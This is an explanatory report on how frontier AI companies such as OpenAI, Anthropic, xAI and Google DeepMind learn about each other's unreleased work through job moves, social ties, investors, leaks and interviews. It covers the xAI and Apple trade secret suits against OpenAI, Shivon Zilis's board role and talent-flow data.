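# How Frontier AI Companies Learn About Each Other's Progress

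## What AI companies want to know about rivals and how word reaches them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, develop AI models that are among the most capable. They keep much of their work secret, including how they train their models, how well the models perform before release and what they plan to build next. Rivals still learn about this work because researchers change employers, friends at different companies talk, investors and suppliers deal with several companies at once, and documents leak. A channel is a route by which information about one company's unpublished work reaches another.

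News of rivals' progress matters a good deal when a company decides how fast to go. Suppose a company has finished training a model and its safety staff ask for three more months of testing. If the nearest rival is a year behind, the delay costs some revenue. If the rival is three weeks from releasing something comparable, the company may lose its lead, and the public gets a powerful model anyway, perhaps a less thoroughly tested one. The company has to guess which situation it is in.

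Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has safety rules that depend partly on how close it believes its rivals are. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, commits it to delaying a "highly capable" model until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". A model counts as highly capable if, roughly, it could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost or is linked to a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that its lead is significant. Anthropic also promises to match the safety of competitors who have such models, if it has strong evidence about their precautions. It concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether either commitment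 applies. It keeps the option of pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic's condition about rivals is recent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version, from 2023, to pause whenever it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did. OpenAI's clause is narrower. It may adjust its own safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, after it has "rigorously" confirmed that the risks have changed. Releases are public, so OpenAI can check that condition largely from public information. Anthropic's condition depends on what a rival will build soon, which is much harder to find out. Companies do face the choice of whether to pause in practice. On 30 November 2026 the MP David Reed asked the British government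 about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. The written exchange, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), gives no details of the pause.

### What a company wants to know, and what a remark can carry

A frontier AI company would like to know five things about a rival: its release dates, unreleased capabilities, training methods, computing power and intentions. Some of these are much easier than others to pass on accurately in casual conversation.

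Release dates travel best. A date fits in a sentence, anyone can repeat it, and time soon proves it right or wrong.

Rivals can learn that an unreleased capability exists more easily than they can learn how good it is. Buck Shlegeris of the safety research group Redwood Research gives two examples of unreleased models in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the main stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months. One sentence about either would have told a rival something important. But a secondhand remark is unlikely to establish how good a model is, because judging that takes test results and someone able to interpret them, and even those may not settle the matter. The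 evaluation organisation METR examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain.

A remark can reveal that a training method works, which saves a rival from paying to find out. Shlegeris notes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. The core of that result fits in a sentence, but passing on most methods requires code, documents or tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement (such as knowing which experiments fail) that people carry with them and rarely write down.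 Companies also misjudge what their rivals already know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about its way of training models to reason step by step.

The number of chips a company has is easy to pass on, but describing how the company uses them requires internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the division of computing power as one of three measurements that the company has begun to publish, on the grounds that the public cannot see inside AI labs.

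A company can easily state its intentions, but they are perhaps the hardest kind of information for rivals to rely on. Anthropic published a promise to pause and then rewrote it, so a private remark about next year's plans deserves even less trust. Each company's plans also depend on what it believes about the others, so an accurate report of a plan can become outdated as soon as the company learns something new about a rival.

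Unreleased capabilities probably matter most for the decision about testing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a formal model in which rivals see a company's internal capabilities only after a lag. In the model, a longer lag makes it more tempting to break an agreement to slow down, because the company can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A channel that gives rivals early word of these capabilities shortens the lag.

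### The channels

- Job moves. A researcher who changes employer takes along knowledge of what the old one was doing, and a job interview can reveal some of it even if no move follows. In 2026, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a month.
- Social ties. Former colleagues and friends at different companies talk about work. Shlegeris, who puts the value of an insider's private information at about two and a half months of foresight, often hears about one company from friends at another.
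- Investors and cloud providers. An investor may hold stakes in two rivals, and a cloud provider may rent computers to both and know how much each uses. Axios describes labs that invest in one another, buy one another's services and rely on the same clouds.
- Suppliers. Firms that sell chips, data or specialist labour learn what their customers order and when, and sometimes what for.
- Leaked documents. A memo, a draft or a piece of code can carry detail that no conversation would, though it may be out of date or record only its writer's opinion.
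- Rumours. These are reports whose origin the hearer cannot identify. Many begin in one of the other channels and lose their source on the way.

Outside evaluators may become another channel. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays the account of two people familiar with talks between AI companies and the reviewers who will work inside them. They said Anthropic and OpenAI feared that reviewers could take secrets to rivals. The ideas discussed included having company staff watch the review teams and barring reviewers from working at two labs at once. The account includes no case of a reviewer taking secrets to a rival.

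People also use these channels to pass on information deliberately. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes asking recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always then took much more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of a strategy he favours, but it suggests that candidates may tell a rival something because another company asked them to.

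### Why informal word matters more as companies publish less

The less a company publishes, the more its rivals must rely on such routes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that leading models are nearly indistinguishable and that frontier labs are disclosing less. When models are that close, a few weeks' difference can decide who leads. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and xAI scored 14. Training data and training computation, two of the things a rival would most like to know about, were among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

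Stanford HAI reports that transparency fell in 2025 after rising the year before. Part of that fall may be due to how transparency was measured. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers set a stricter standard for useful disclosure, and that they gathered the information themselves for some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, that did not submit a report.

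AI companies can learn little about their rivals from scientific papers. Xu Yue (许悦, 2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), reports on a study by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues of all 317 AI companies that had been privately valued above $1 billion by 2025. More than half had never led a paper. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of all citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more qualifying papers. The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where these companies now publish much of what they do release. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told Xu that AI companies have a commercial reason to publish little, since a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company often gains little from disclosure.

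Companies also hold back material because they expect rivals to use it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other AI developers. When a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Irish operations, declined to supply the full report and accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify.

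AI companies occasionally publish data on their own progress. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of its models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded with Anthropic's own record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), remarking that "Labs rarely share this kind of data".

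### Competitive intelligence and theft

Competitive intelligence means collecting and assessing information about a rival, and it is lawful unless it involves theft, deception or breach of confidence. The legal limit depends on what counts as a trade secret. The treatise chapter *§ 5.01 Introduction* defines a trade secret under US law as information that is not public, that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect, and that has economic value because others do not generally know it.

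Taking such information is unlawful when the taker uses "improper means". Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, quoted in *§ 6.03 Misappropriation Under the DTSA*, these include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. Reverse engineering and independent derivation are lawful. According to the law firm FisherBroyles (2024), a person who knowingly accepts a secret from someone breaching a duty of confidence has also acquired it improperly. An engineer who hears a secret from a friend can therefore be in trouble even without asking for it, if the engineer knows that the friend has no right to tell.

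In practice, once a claim has passed through three people, the hearer often cannot tell whether the first of them broke a promise or whether the claim was ever a trade secret. Tips that an approach works raise a further difficulty. Weber and Lee (2025) explain in *Trade Secrets 2025* that trade secret law does not apply to independent developers, partly because they acquired nothing from the owner. A company that hears a rival's method works and then builds its own version has built it independently, but its choice of what to build depended on the tip.

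### Judging a report

Four questions help in judging any report about a rival.

Many reports about rivals are partly true, so it helps to split them into separate claims and check whether each is true. A rumour, for example, may name the right model but get the month wrong.

A specific claim about a rival, such as that a named model will appear in March at a certain level of performance, is more useful than a vague one because it can turn out to be false. "They have something big" is nearly always true of a frontier company, so it rules out almost nothing.

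The value of a report depends partly on its advance notice, the time between when it reaches a rival and when the facts become public. A correct report that arrives the day before an announcement changes few decisions about safety testing.

Rivals that hear the news may change their schedules, start a project, tell their staff to work harder, or ignore it. How they responded is the hardest of the four questions to answer, because a company that speeds up after a rumour might have been about to do so anyway.

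These questions are easiest to answer afterwards, but a company has to decide how far to believe a report when it hears it. The likelihood ratio helps with this decision. It is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a customer thinks there is a one in five chance that the local bakery will close this month, and a neighbour says that it will. The customer estimates a 60% chance that the neighbour would say so if the bakery were closing, and a 20% chance if it were not, because the neighbour mishears things. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the customer's original odds of 1 to 4 by 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%.

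Two more neighbours, each as reliable as the first, now say the same. If each found out separately, the customer can multiply the odds by 3 twice more, which brings them to 27 to 4, or about 87%. If both are repeating what the first neighbour told them, their reports add no evidence and the probability stays at 43%. Treating reports from one origin as independent is called common-source error, and here it doubles the customer's belief. The mistake is easy to make in a field this closely connected, where a former colleague, an investor and a newsletter may all be passing on one conversation.

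Silence is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. If the neighbour had chatted without mentioning the bakery, the ratio would have been 40/80, and the customer's estimate would have fallen to about 11%. Silence is weaker evidence about a company that practises compartmentalisation, which means giving each employee access only to the secrets their work requires, because few people there could start a rumour even if there were something to tell.

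### Narrowing uncertainty and spreading alarm

A channel narrows uncertainty when it shrinks the range of plausible rival positions and keeps the true position within that range. For example, a company might believe its rival is one to twelve months behind, then hear a report and revise its estimate to two to four months. The report has helped if the real gap is three months, but if the gap is nine months, it has made the company more confident in a wrong estimate.

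A channel spreads alarm when it makes people more confident in a rival's lead than the evidence available at the time justifies. The customer who counts three neighbours as three sources and becomes 87% confident that the bakery will close is alarmed in this sense, even if it does close. A company that concludes from good evidence that a rival is about to overtake it is not alarmed in this sense, however unwelcome the conclusion. A false alarm is a report that overstates a rival's progress and leads people to believe or act on the overstatement.

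A report about a rival can get a model's release date right but exaggerate what the model can do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that when competitors announce breakthroughs, other companies rush out their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. If so, a false rumour of a breakthrough could have the same effect.

Companies can also underestimate their rivals. Shlegeris recalls that DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, turned out much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies. A company that underestimates its rivals may take the time for a long safety test because it believes nobody is close.

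## Court records: job changes, interviews and a divided board member

Lawsuits provide some of the most detailed public evidence of how information passes between AI companies. Before a US civil trial, each side can require the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath, a process called discovery. Discovery can reveal private messages, records of job interviews and testimony that the people involved would not have published. Unlike a source talking to a reporter, a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution.

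Court cases are a poor sample of how AI companies learn about each other. A company sues only if it notices that information was taken, can identify who took it and thinks a lawsuit is worth the trouble. Copying files leaves traces on a company's computers, unlike a conversation over dinner, so the cases probably overstate the role of stolen files relative to talk. Personal quarrels also distort the sample. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and later founded its rival xAI, and OpenAI (2025) described in a court filing a string of lawsuits that Musk had brought since February 2024. Much of the evidence comes from suits by Musk or xAI, so it may reflect one feud more than the habits of the industry.

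A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, contains only the claims of the side that wrote it, and that side has reason to exaggerate. xAI told a court that files taken by one engineer could save rivals "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". OpenAI's lawyers later told the same judge that xAI was "failing in the marketplace and hemorrhaging talent". Lawyers would probably have written much the same whether or not the claims were true, so each remark has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and doesn't help show which company was ahead.

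The messages may be missing. In a separate case in Texas, OpenAI (2026) alleged that xAI had destroyed relevant messages.

### The case against Xuechen Li

On 28 August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li had joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and worked on every part of the technology behind Grok, its chatbot. In the summer of 2025 xAI helped Li sell about $7 million of company shares. The company alleges that on 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, Li copied confidential files from a work laptop to personal storage, and renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. Li resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI starting on 19 August.

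xAI called these facts "beyond dispute", on the grounds that Li had admitted taking the material in a handwritten document, with a lawyer present. Yet Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Stempel (2026), in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*. A reader who saw only the complaint would think the matter closed.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled within days. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which Lin signed on 2 September, barred Li from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with anyone at those companies. Both bans were to last until the order expired or xAI confirmed that Li no longer held any of its confidential information. Li also had to surrender devices and online accounts for examination,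 answer written questions under oath within seven days and sit for questioning within ten, though Li could object on the ground of self-incrimination.

The ban on conversation is unusual. Deleting files does not erase what an engineer remembers, and for a few weeks the court also barred the engineer from sharing that knowledge in conversation. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

### xAI's case against OpenAI

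xAI sued OpenAI itself on 24 September 2025, saying that it had discovered a wider campaign while investigating Li. "OpenAI is targeting those individuals with knowledge of xAI's key technologies," it wrote, in a passage that Claims Journal's *Musk's xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025) quotes. The technologies included its source code and its methods for launching data centres quickly. xAI pointed to eight engineers and executives who had left that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI.

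Its claims about those people varied a good deal, as Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) shows:

- Li allegedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account.
- A second engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, allegedly copied files to a personal device. They included a recording of a meeting at which Musk discussed the company's plans, products and commercial contracts.
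- Two people reportedly admitted keeping work chats on their own devices after leaving, and later sharing the information with a third party whom nobody has identified.
- One tried to open an internal xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI, and failed.
- Two changed jobs without, as far as xAI alleged, taking anything.

The recording might have been more useful than the code to a rival trying to judge xAI's progress. Anyone can follow a chief executive talking about what the company will sell next, while engineers would need time to understand another company's code.

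Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 and gave xAI until 17 March to submit an amended one. At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would show that the law was broken. Lin decided they would not, because xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote.

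xAI's best evidence of OpenAI's involvement was that two of the employees had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter at around the time they took files. Lin found this too little to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them. Nor was it enough that new recruits might possess xAI's secrets, since possession alone is not misappropriation. Lin reasoned that a looser rule would threaten any company that happened to hire someone who had improperly taken files from a previous job.

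xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for more evidence. Lin refused, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports, because xAI should have investigated before it sued.

The new complaint, filed in March, was much narrower and focused on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI had wanted the secrets behind Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, because OpenAI knew that its own forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. xAI also said that OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning, a way of training a model by rewarding good answers, and that Li understood the technique.

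If true, this would be a case of a company using a job interview to fill a specific gap in its knowledge, but the evidence was thin. xAI had a set of slides by Li with the words "confidential material" on the first one, and an xAI employee said that later slides contained trade secrets. But according to heise online's *AI secrets*, xAI never alleged that Li had used those slides in the application process. OpenAI argued in April that the whole claim rested on speculation about the interview, according to MLex's *OpenAI files reply in support of dismissing of x.Ai's US trade secret* (2026).

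On 15 June 2026 Lin dismissed the case for good, though xAI could still appeal. In the order, quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026), Lin wrote that xAI was treating a question about a candidate's experience as if it were encouragement to give away secrets. Asking Li to discuss previous work was "a routine part of the hiring process" and did not, "without more", support an inference that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal anything confidential. Otherwise, Lin added, employers could face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work".

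The words "confidential material" on the slide might have referred to the non-disclosure agreement that Li signed when applying to OpenAI, or to information that was sensitive but not a trade secret. So even if OpenAI's staff had seen the slide, that would not have shown they knew secrets were coming. According to heise online's summary of the ruling, proof that OpenAI knew Li had obtained secrets unlawfully would not have been enough either. xAI had to allege that OpenAI actively acquired, used or passed on the secrets.

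### What a company may ask a rival's employees

Under the two rulings, a company can hire several people from one rival in a short time, ask them what they worked on, and use the answers to decide where they would fit best. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) notes that xAI had presented even this last step as part of a scheme, but that Lin considered it routine.

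California law is also unusually favourable to people who change jobs. In many other places, a company can ask a court to act solely on the likelihood that a former employee in a similar new job will inevitably use what they know. The trade secret lawyer Sarah Tishler (2026) explains in *XAI V. OpenAI* that California courts reject this argument, known as inevitable disclosure. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), the court reasoned that accepting it would in effect turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete clause, which state policy does not permit.

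Some conduct could still make the new employer liable. Tishler lists the kinds of evidence that xAI needed but did not have: a recruiter telling candidates to bring confidential material, a job offer conditional on their delivering it, or signs of xAI's secrets in OpenAI's products or internal systems.

The candidate has much less freedom than the interviewer. xAI's employment agreement, quoted in its complaint against Li, protects trade secrets and also "any other non-public information" that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. A researcher who tells an interviewer that xAI spent four months on a training method and then gave it up has probably broken that agreement. The interviewer's company faces less legal risk, because the remark may not be a trade secret and because, by Lin's reasoning, an ordinary question about past work is not an inducement to reveal one. The risk grows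 if the interviewer presses for details or the company knowingly uses a secret.

This makes interviews a promising source of information for a company that wants to stay within the law. If it asks ten researchers from the same rival what they did last year, it may learn which of the rival's projects have grown and which have closed, even if each answer is unremarkable. But candidates want the job, so they have a motive to exaggerate the importance or success of their projects. An interviewer who believed every account would tend to overestimate the rival.

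### Why the dismissal does not show that no information moved

OpenAI says that it never acquired any of xAI's secrets and that Li never worked there. Lin's rulings do not establish whether the first statement is true, because Lin decided that xAI's claims would not be enough even if they were accurate. After the first dismissal, Tishler wrote that the central question was whether xAI could find evidence against OpenAI from public information, without discovery. xAI could not, which is what one would expect if OpenAI did nothing wrong, but also quite likely if the evidence was inside OpenAI.

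xAI had also weakened its own case by acting quickly. Because its restraining order kept Li out of OpenAI, xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had put Li's files to use. The order came after the recruitment, however, so it could not undo anything that Li had already said in an interview.

Even with full access, xAI would have struggled to prove that a stolen file had shaped a model. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, also by Tishler, compares the problem with older software cases. In one, Autodesk could show that a competitor's program had the same peculiar bugs as its own. In another, the driverless car company WeRide sued a firm founded by its former chief executive. The new firm demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently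 in that time. The court found this sufficient for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant until trial. The new firm had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide, which was consistent with the theory that it was running WeRide's code.

Signs like these are weaker evidence of theft in AI, where companies constantly release models with new abilities and often pursue the same ideas. A sudden improvement in a rival's reasoning model is nearly as likely without a theft as with one. Its cause is also harder to trace, because the companies do not fully understand how their models work.

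Much useful information would not count as misappropriation. New recruits can use their tacit knowledge without disclosing any secrets, and a court looking for stolen code has no reason to measure that. The case offers good evidence of how people and files left xAI, but almost none about what OpenAI came to believe. xAI's allegations don't show that OpenAI learned anything. They include no message in which someone at OpenAI draws a conclusion about xAI's progress, and no change of plan that followed from such a conclusion.

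### Apple v. OpenAI

Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI concerns devices. OpenAI is preparing to sell hardware, and the files Apple says it lost describe Apple's products. The case is therefore relevant to how OpenAI recruits, not to how AI companies follow each other's models.

Apple's allegations, described in *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026), are more specific than xAI's were. They mainly concern two senior OpenAI employees who used to work at Apple: Tang Tan, the chief hardware officer, and Chang Liu, an electrical engineer. Apple alleges that Tan asked Apple employees to bring hardware components to their job interviews at OpenAI, and advised people who had accepted jobs there to keep quiet about it so that they could stay at Apple as long as possible. It also alleges that Liu kept a work laptop after leaving, used it to download dozens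 of confidential files, and continued to receive secrets from an Apple employee who later moved to OpenAI too.

Apple has since alleged that at least 11 more former employees kept or used its information. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes Apple as calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level".

OpenAI replied with a countersuit on 27 November. Tan and Liu deny many of the allegations. OpenAI says that Apple encourages its staff to keep work files in personal iCloud accounts and to do business through personal iMessage accounts, then uses the resulting confusion to accuse them of theft when they leave. It claims that Apple obtained some of the messages in its complaint by looking at private accounts without permission. OpenAI also says that a former Apple employee, whom it calls Employee X, worked at OpenAI briefly, sent dozens of its confidential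 documents to a personal account and went back to Apple. OpenAI now suspects that Employee X joined to take the documents.

Shultz, writing on 30 November, reports no court ruling on any of these claims. So far the case consists only of the two companies' conflicting accounts.

If Apple can prove the request for components, it will have evidence of a kind that xAI lacked, because a senior OpenAI employee made the request and it went well beyond asking a candidate about past work. The alleged advice to delay resigning would also matter to AI developers. Someone who has secretly accepted a job with a rival and still attends internal meetings can take information that is only days old, while the knowledge of most people who change jobs becomes more outdated each week.

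### Shivon Zilis and the OpenAI board

The fullest court evidence about a personal channel comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk accused Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, of betraying OpenAI's non-profit purpose. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and the jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. The trial made years of private messages public, though the jury did not have to decide whether anyone had passed information to Musk.

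Shivon Zilis, one of the witnesses, had advised OpenAI since 2016 and worked for three of Musk's companies. According to Local News Matters, Zilis testified that during the founders' 2017 talks about money and control, she often told Musk and one of his aides what the other founders had said to her. After Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018, she asked him whether to "stay close and friendly to keep information flowing" or begin to distance herself, and he chose the first option. OpenAI's lawyers also questioned Zilis about emails in which Musk considered hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla, his car company.

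Altman later invited Zilis to join the board, where she served from 2020 to 2023. During that time she had twins with Musk, and the two agreed to keep his paternity confidential. She told Altman and Brockman that he was the father in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it, and the board decided she could stay.

*Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) describes Zilis as a go-between for founders who, as she put it, "were kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". Asked in court whether her loyalties were divided, she said she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". She also testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was on the board.

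The messages are strong evidence for 2018 because Zilis and Musk wrote them at the time, with no reason to expect that a jury would read them. They show that both saw her friendships at OpenAI as a source of information worth keeping. For her years on the board, the evidence is mainly her own testimony, given under oath, though she had an obvious interest in the answer. The earlier arrangement makes it reasonable to doubt her, but it does not prove that she kept reporting to Musk.

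Zilis also got information from Musk's side. In 2023, when Musk was setting up xAI as a competitor to OpenAI, she texted a friend that he "will recruit out of OpenAI" and that she would have to leave the board. The text does not show whether she warned anyone at OpenAI.

Even board members may have known less than their position suggests. Helen Toner, who joined the board in late 2021, testified by video that she was "used to the board not being informed about things". Local News Matters reports that she was concerned that directors had not known in advance about one release of ChatGPT. A researcher several levels below the board may have heard about new models before Zilis did.

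Musk's access does not seem to have made him a good judge of OpenAI's prospects. In December 2018, the same year he asked Zilis to stay close, he wrote to OpenAI's leaders that the company's chance of being relevant beside Google DeepMind was 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". By the time OpenAI published the email in 2024, ChatGPT had made it the best-known AI company in the world. But Musk's forecast was conditional, and OpenAI later obtained far more resources, including $10 billion from Microsoft in 2023.

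But Musk also knew how OpenAI meant to find them. Trial documents showed that he was aware of its plan for a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors, and that he considered investing. He decided against it and told OpenAI that he was "supportive in spirit". He may have had other reasons for staying out, but he appears to have badly underestimated what OpenAI could achieve, despite having a friend inside the company, years of experience as its co-founder and advance knowledge of the plan.

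## Employment and patent data on what knowledge moves with researchers

Employment data cover thousands of ordinary job moves, while lawsuits cover only the few that end in a dispute. The data show where people worked but not what they told their new employers.

### Who moves where

The newest figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind hired about 12 of these researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two for each one who left in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

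The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) had earlier used LinkedIn profiles to measure retention, the share of new employees who were still at a company two years later. These employees joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so the results may no longer hold. SignalFire (2026) did not update them in its next annual report.

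| Company | Researchers hired for each one who left | Yearly growth in research staff | Employees who stayed two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 67% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given | 64% |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 78% |

The hiring and growth figures come from Zeki, and the retention figures from SignalFire. Meta's retention figure covers the whole company because LinkedIn does not list its AI staff separately.

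The hiring ratio depends on both growth and departures. If two companies each lose 100 researchers in a year, but one hires 2,200 and the other 200, their ratios are 22 and 2. In SignalFire's data, DeepMind kept its new employees almost as well as Anthropic did, so its low ratio may partly reflect slower growth.

Zeki's figures can be used to estimate how many people leave. If Anthropic's research staff grew by 152% in a year and it hired 22 people for each one who left, about 7% of its starting staff left. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21%. SignalFire's retention figures imply that about 11% of Anthropic's new employees and 18% of OpenAI's left each year. Both methods suggest that people leave OpenAI at a considerably higher rate, though they differ on the size of the gap. The estimates from Zeki's data are crude because its growth rates seem to cover several years and its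 hiring ratios only one.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. SignalFire acknowledges that DeepMind had a larger team to lose people from, but doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. Even so, Anthropic has probably learned more about these two rivals through hiring than they have about it. But one senior researcher who leaves Anthropic could tell a rival more than Anthropic learns from a dozen junior hires.

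Academic studies cover more companies but are less specific to frontier AI. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace how people in AI jobs moved between firms from 2010 to 2022. The 10% of firms that received the most of these people took in 73% of them in 2022, up from 56% in 2010. Firms also lost central positions in the network of AI job moves more often than in the network for other jobs. In the United States, about 73% of the most central 10% of firms stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with about 91% for jobs outside AI.

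The same study found that firms that became more central had a higher market value the following year, after allowing for the size of their AI workforce. New hires may have brought useful knowledge, or AI workers may prefer to join companies with good prospects. JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were among the ten most central American firms, so many of these moves had nothing to do with training frontier models.

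*Pathways to AGI* (2026) concentrates on the organisations that train frontier models. It describes a small, dense network of people centred on OpenAI, where more moves begin and more end than at any other organisation. In a network like that, most companies will employ someone who used to work at OpenAI.

### What a new hire knows

Noam Shazeer, who had co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026. John Jumper, who had won the Nobel prize for AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, announced a move to Anthropic two days after Shazeer's news. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

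Jumper, Adler and Pritzel were best known for AlphaFold, which does not compete with any Anthropic product. But UC Today's *Google Talent Moves to Anthropic, Raising Prospect of Scientific AI Push* reports that Adler had worked on AI coding systems and Pritzel on pretraining. Both are central to building a model like Claude, so the two less famous recruits may have known more than Jumper about the work where Google and Anthropic compete.

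A senior researcher's tacit knowledge lasts longest. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* mentions judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience running enormous experiments, and the ability to attract other scientists. Someone who has learned to notice early that a large training run is going wrong can use that skill for years, at any company.

In *OpenAI's Hidden Weapon*, The Information reported that OpenAI hired at least five Google AI employees in the months before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they were instrumental in getting the chatbot ready. The report relied on one unnamed person. If the report is right, former Google staff helped OpenAI release a product that Google's leaders came to see as a threat to their search engine. They could have used their skills to do this without revealing any of Google's plans.

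A new hire also knows which approaches the old employer tried and abandoned. This knowledge can save a rival months of work, and it stays useful longer than knowing a release date. But it can also mislead, because a method that failed on a small model may work on a larger one, and the first team may have given up because of a bug it never found. The new hire may not know why the experiment failed, particularly if another team ran it.

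Knowledge of a company's plans goes out of date fastest. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026 and aimed to make the next version widely available in June, four months later. According to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic moved faster, releasing two significant updates to its Claude Opus model and introducing Mythos, a new class of models, in the same period. At that pace, a researcher who knows what a company will release next has information that will be public within months.

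A change of leadership can make plans obsolete even sooner. In August, about two months after Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, handed day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu. What the two researchers knew about Hassabis's priorities may no longer have been a good guide to what DeepMind would do. This fits Shlegeris's estimate of two and a half months of foresight. Hiring is therefore more useful for acquiring skill than for keeping track of a rival.

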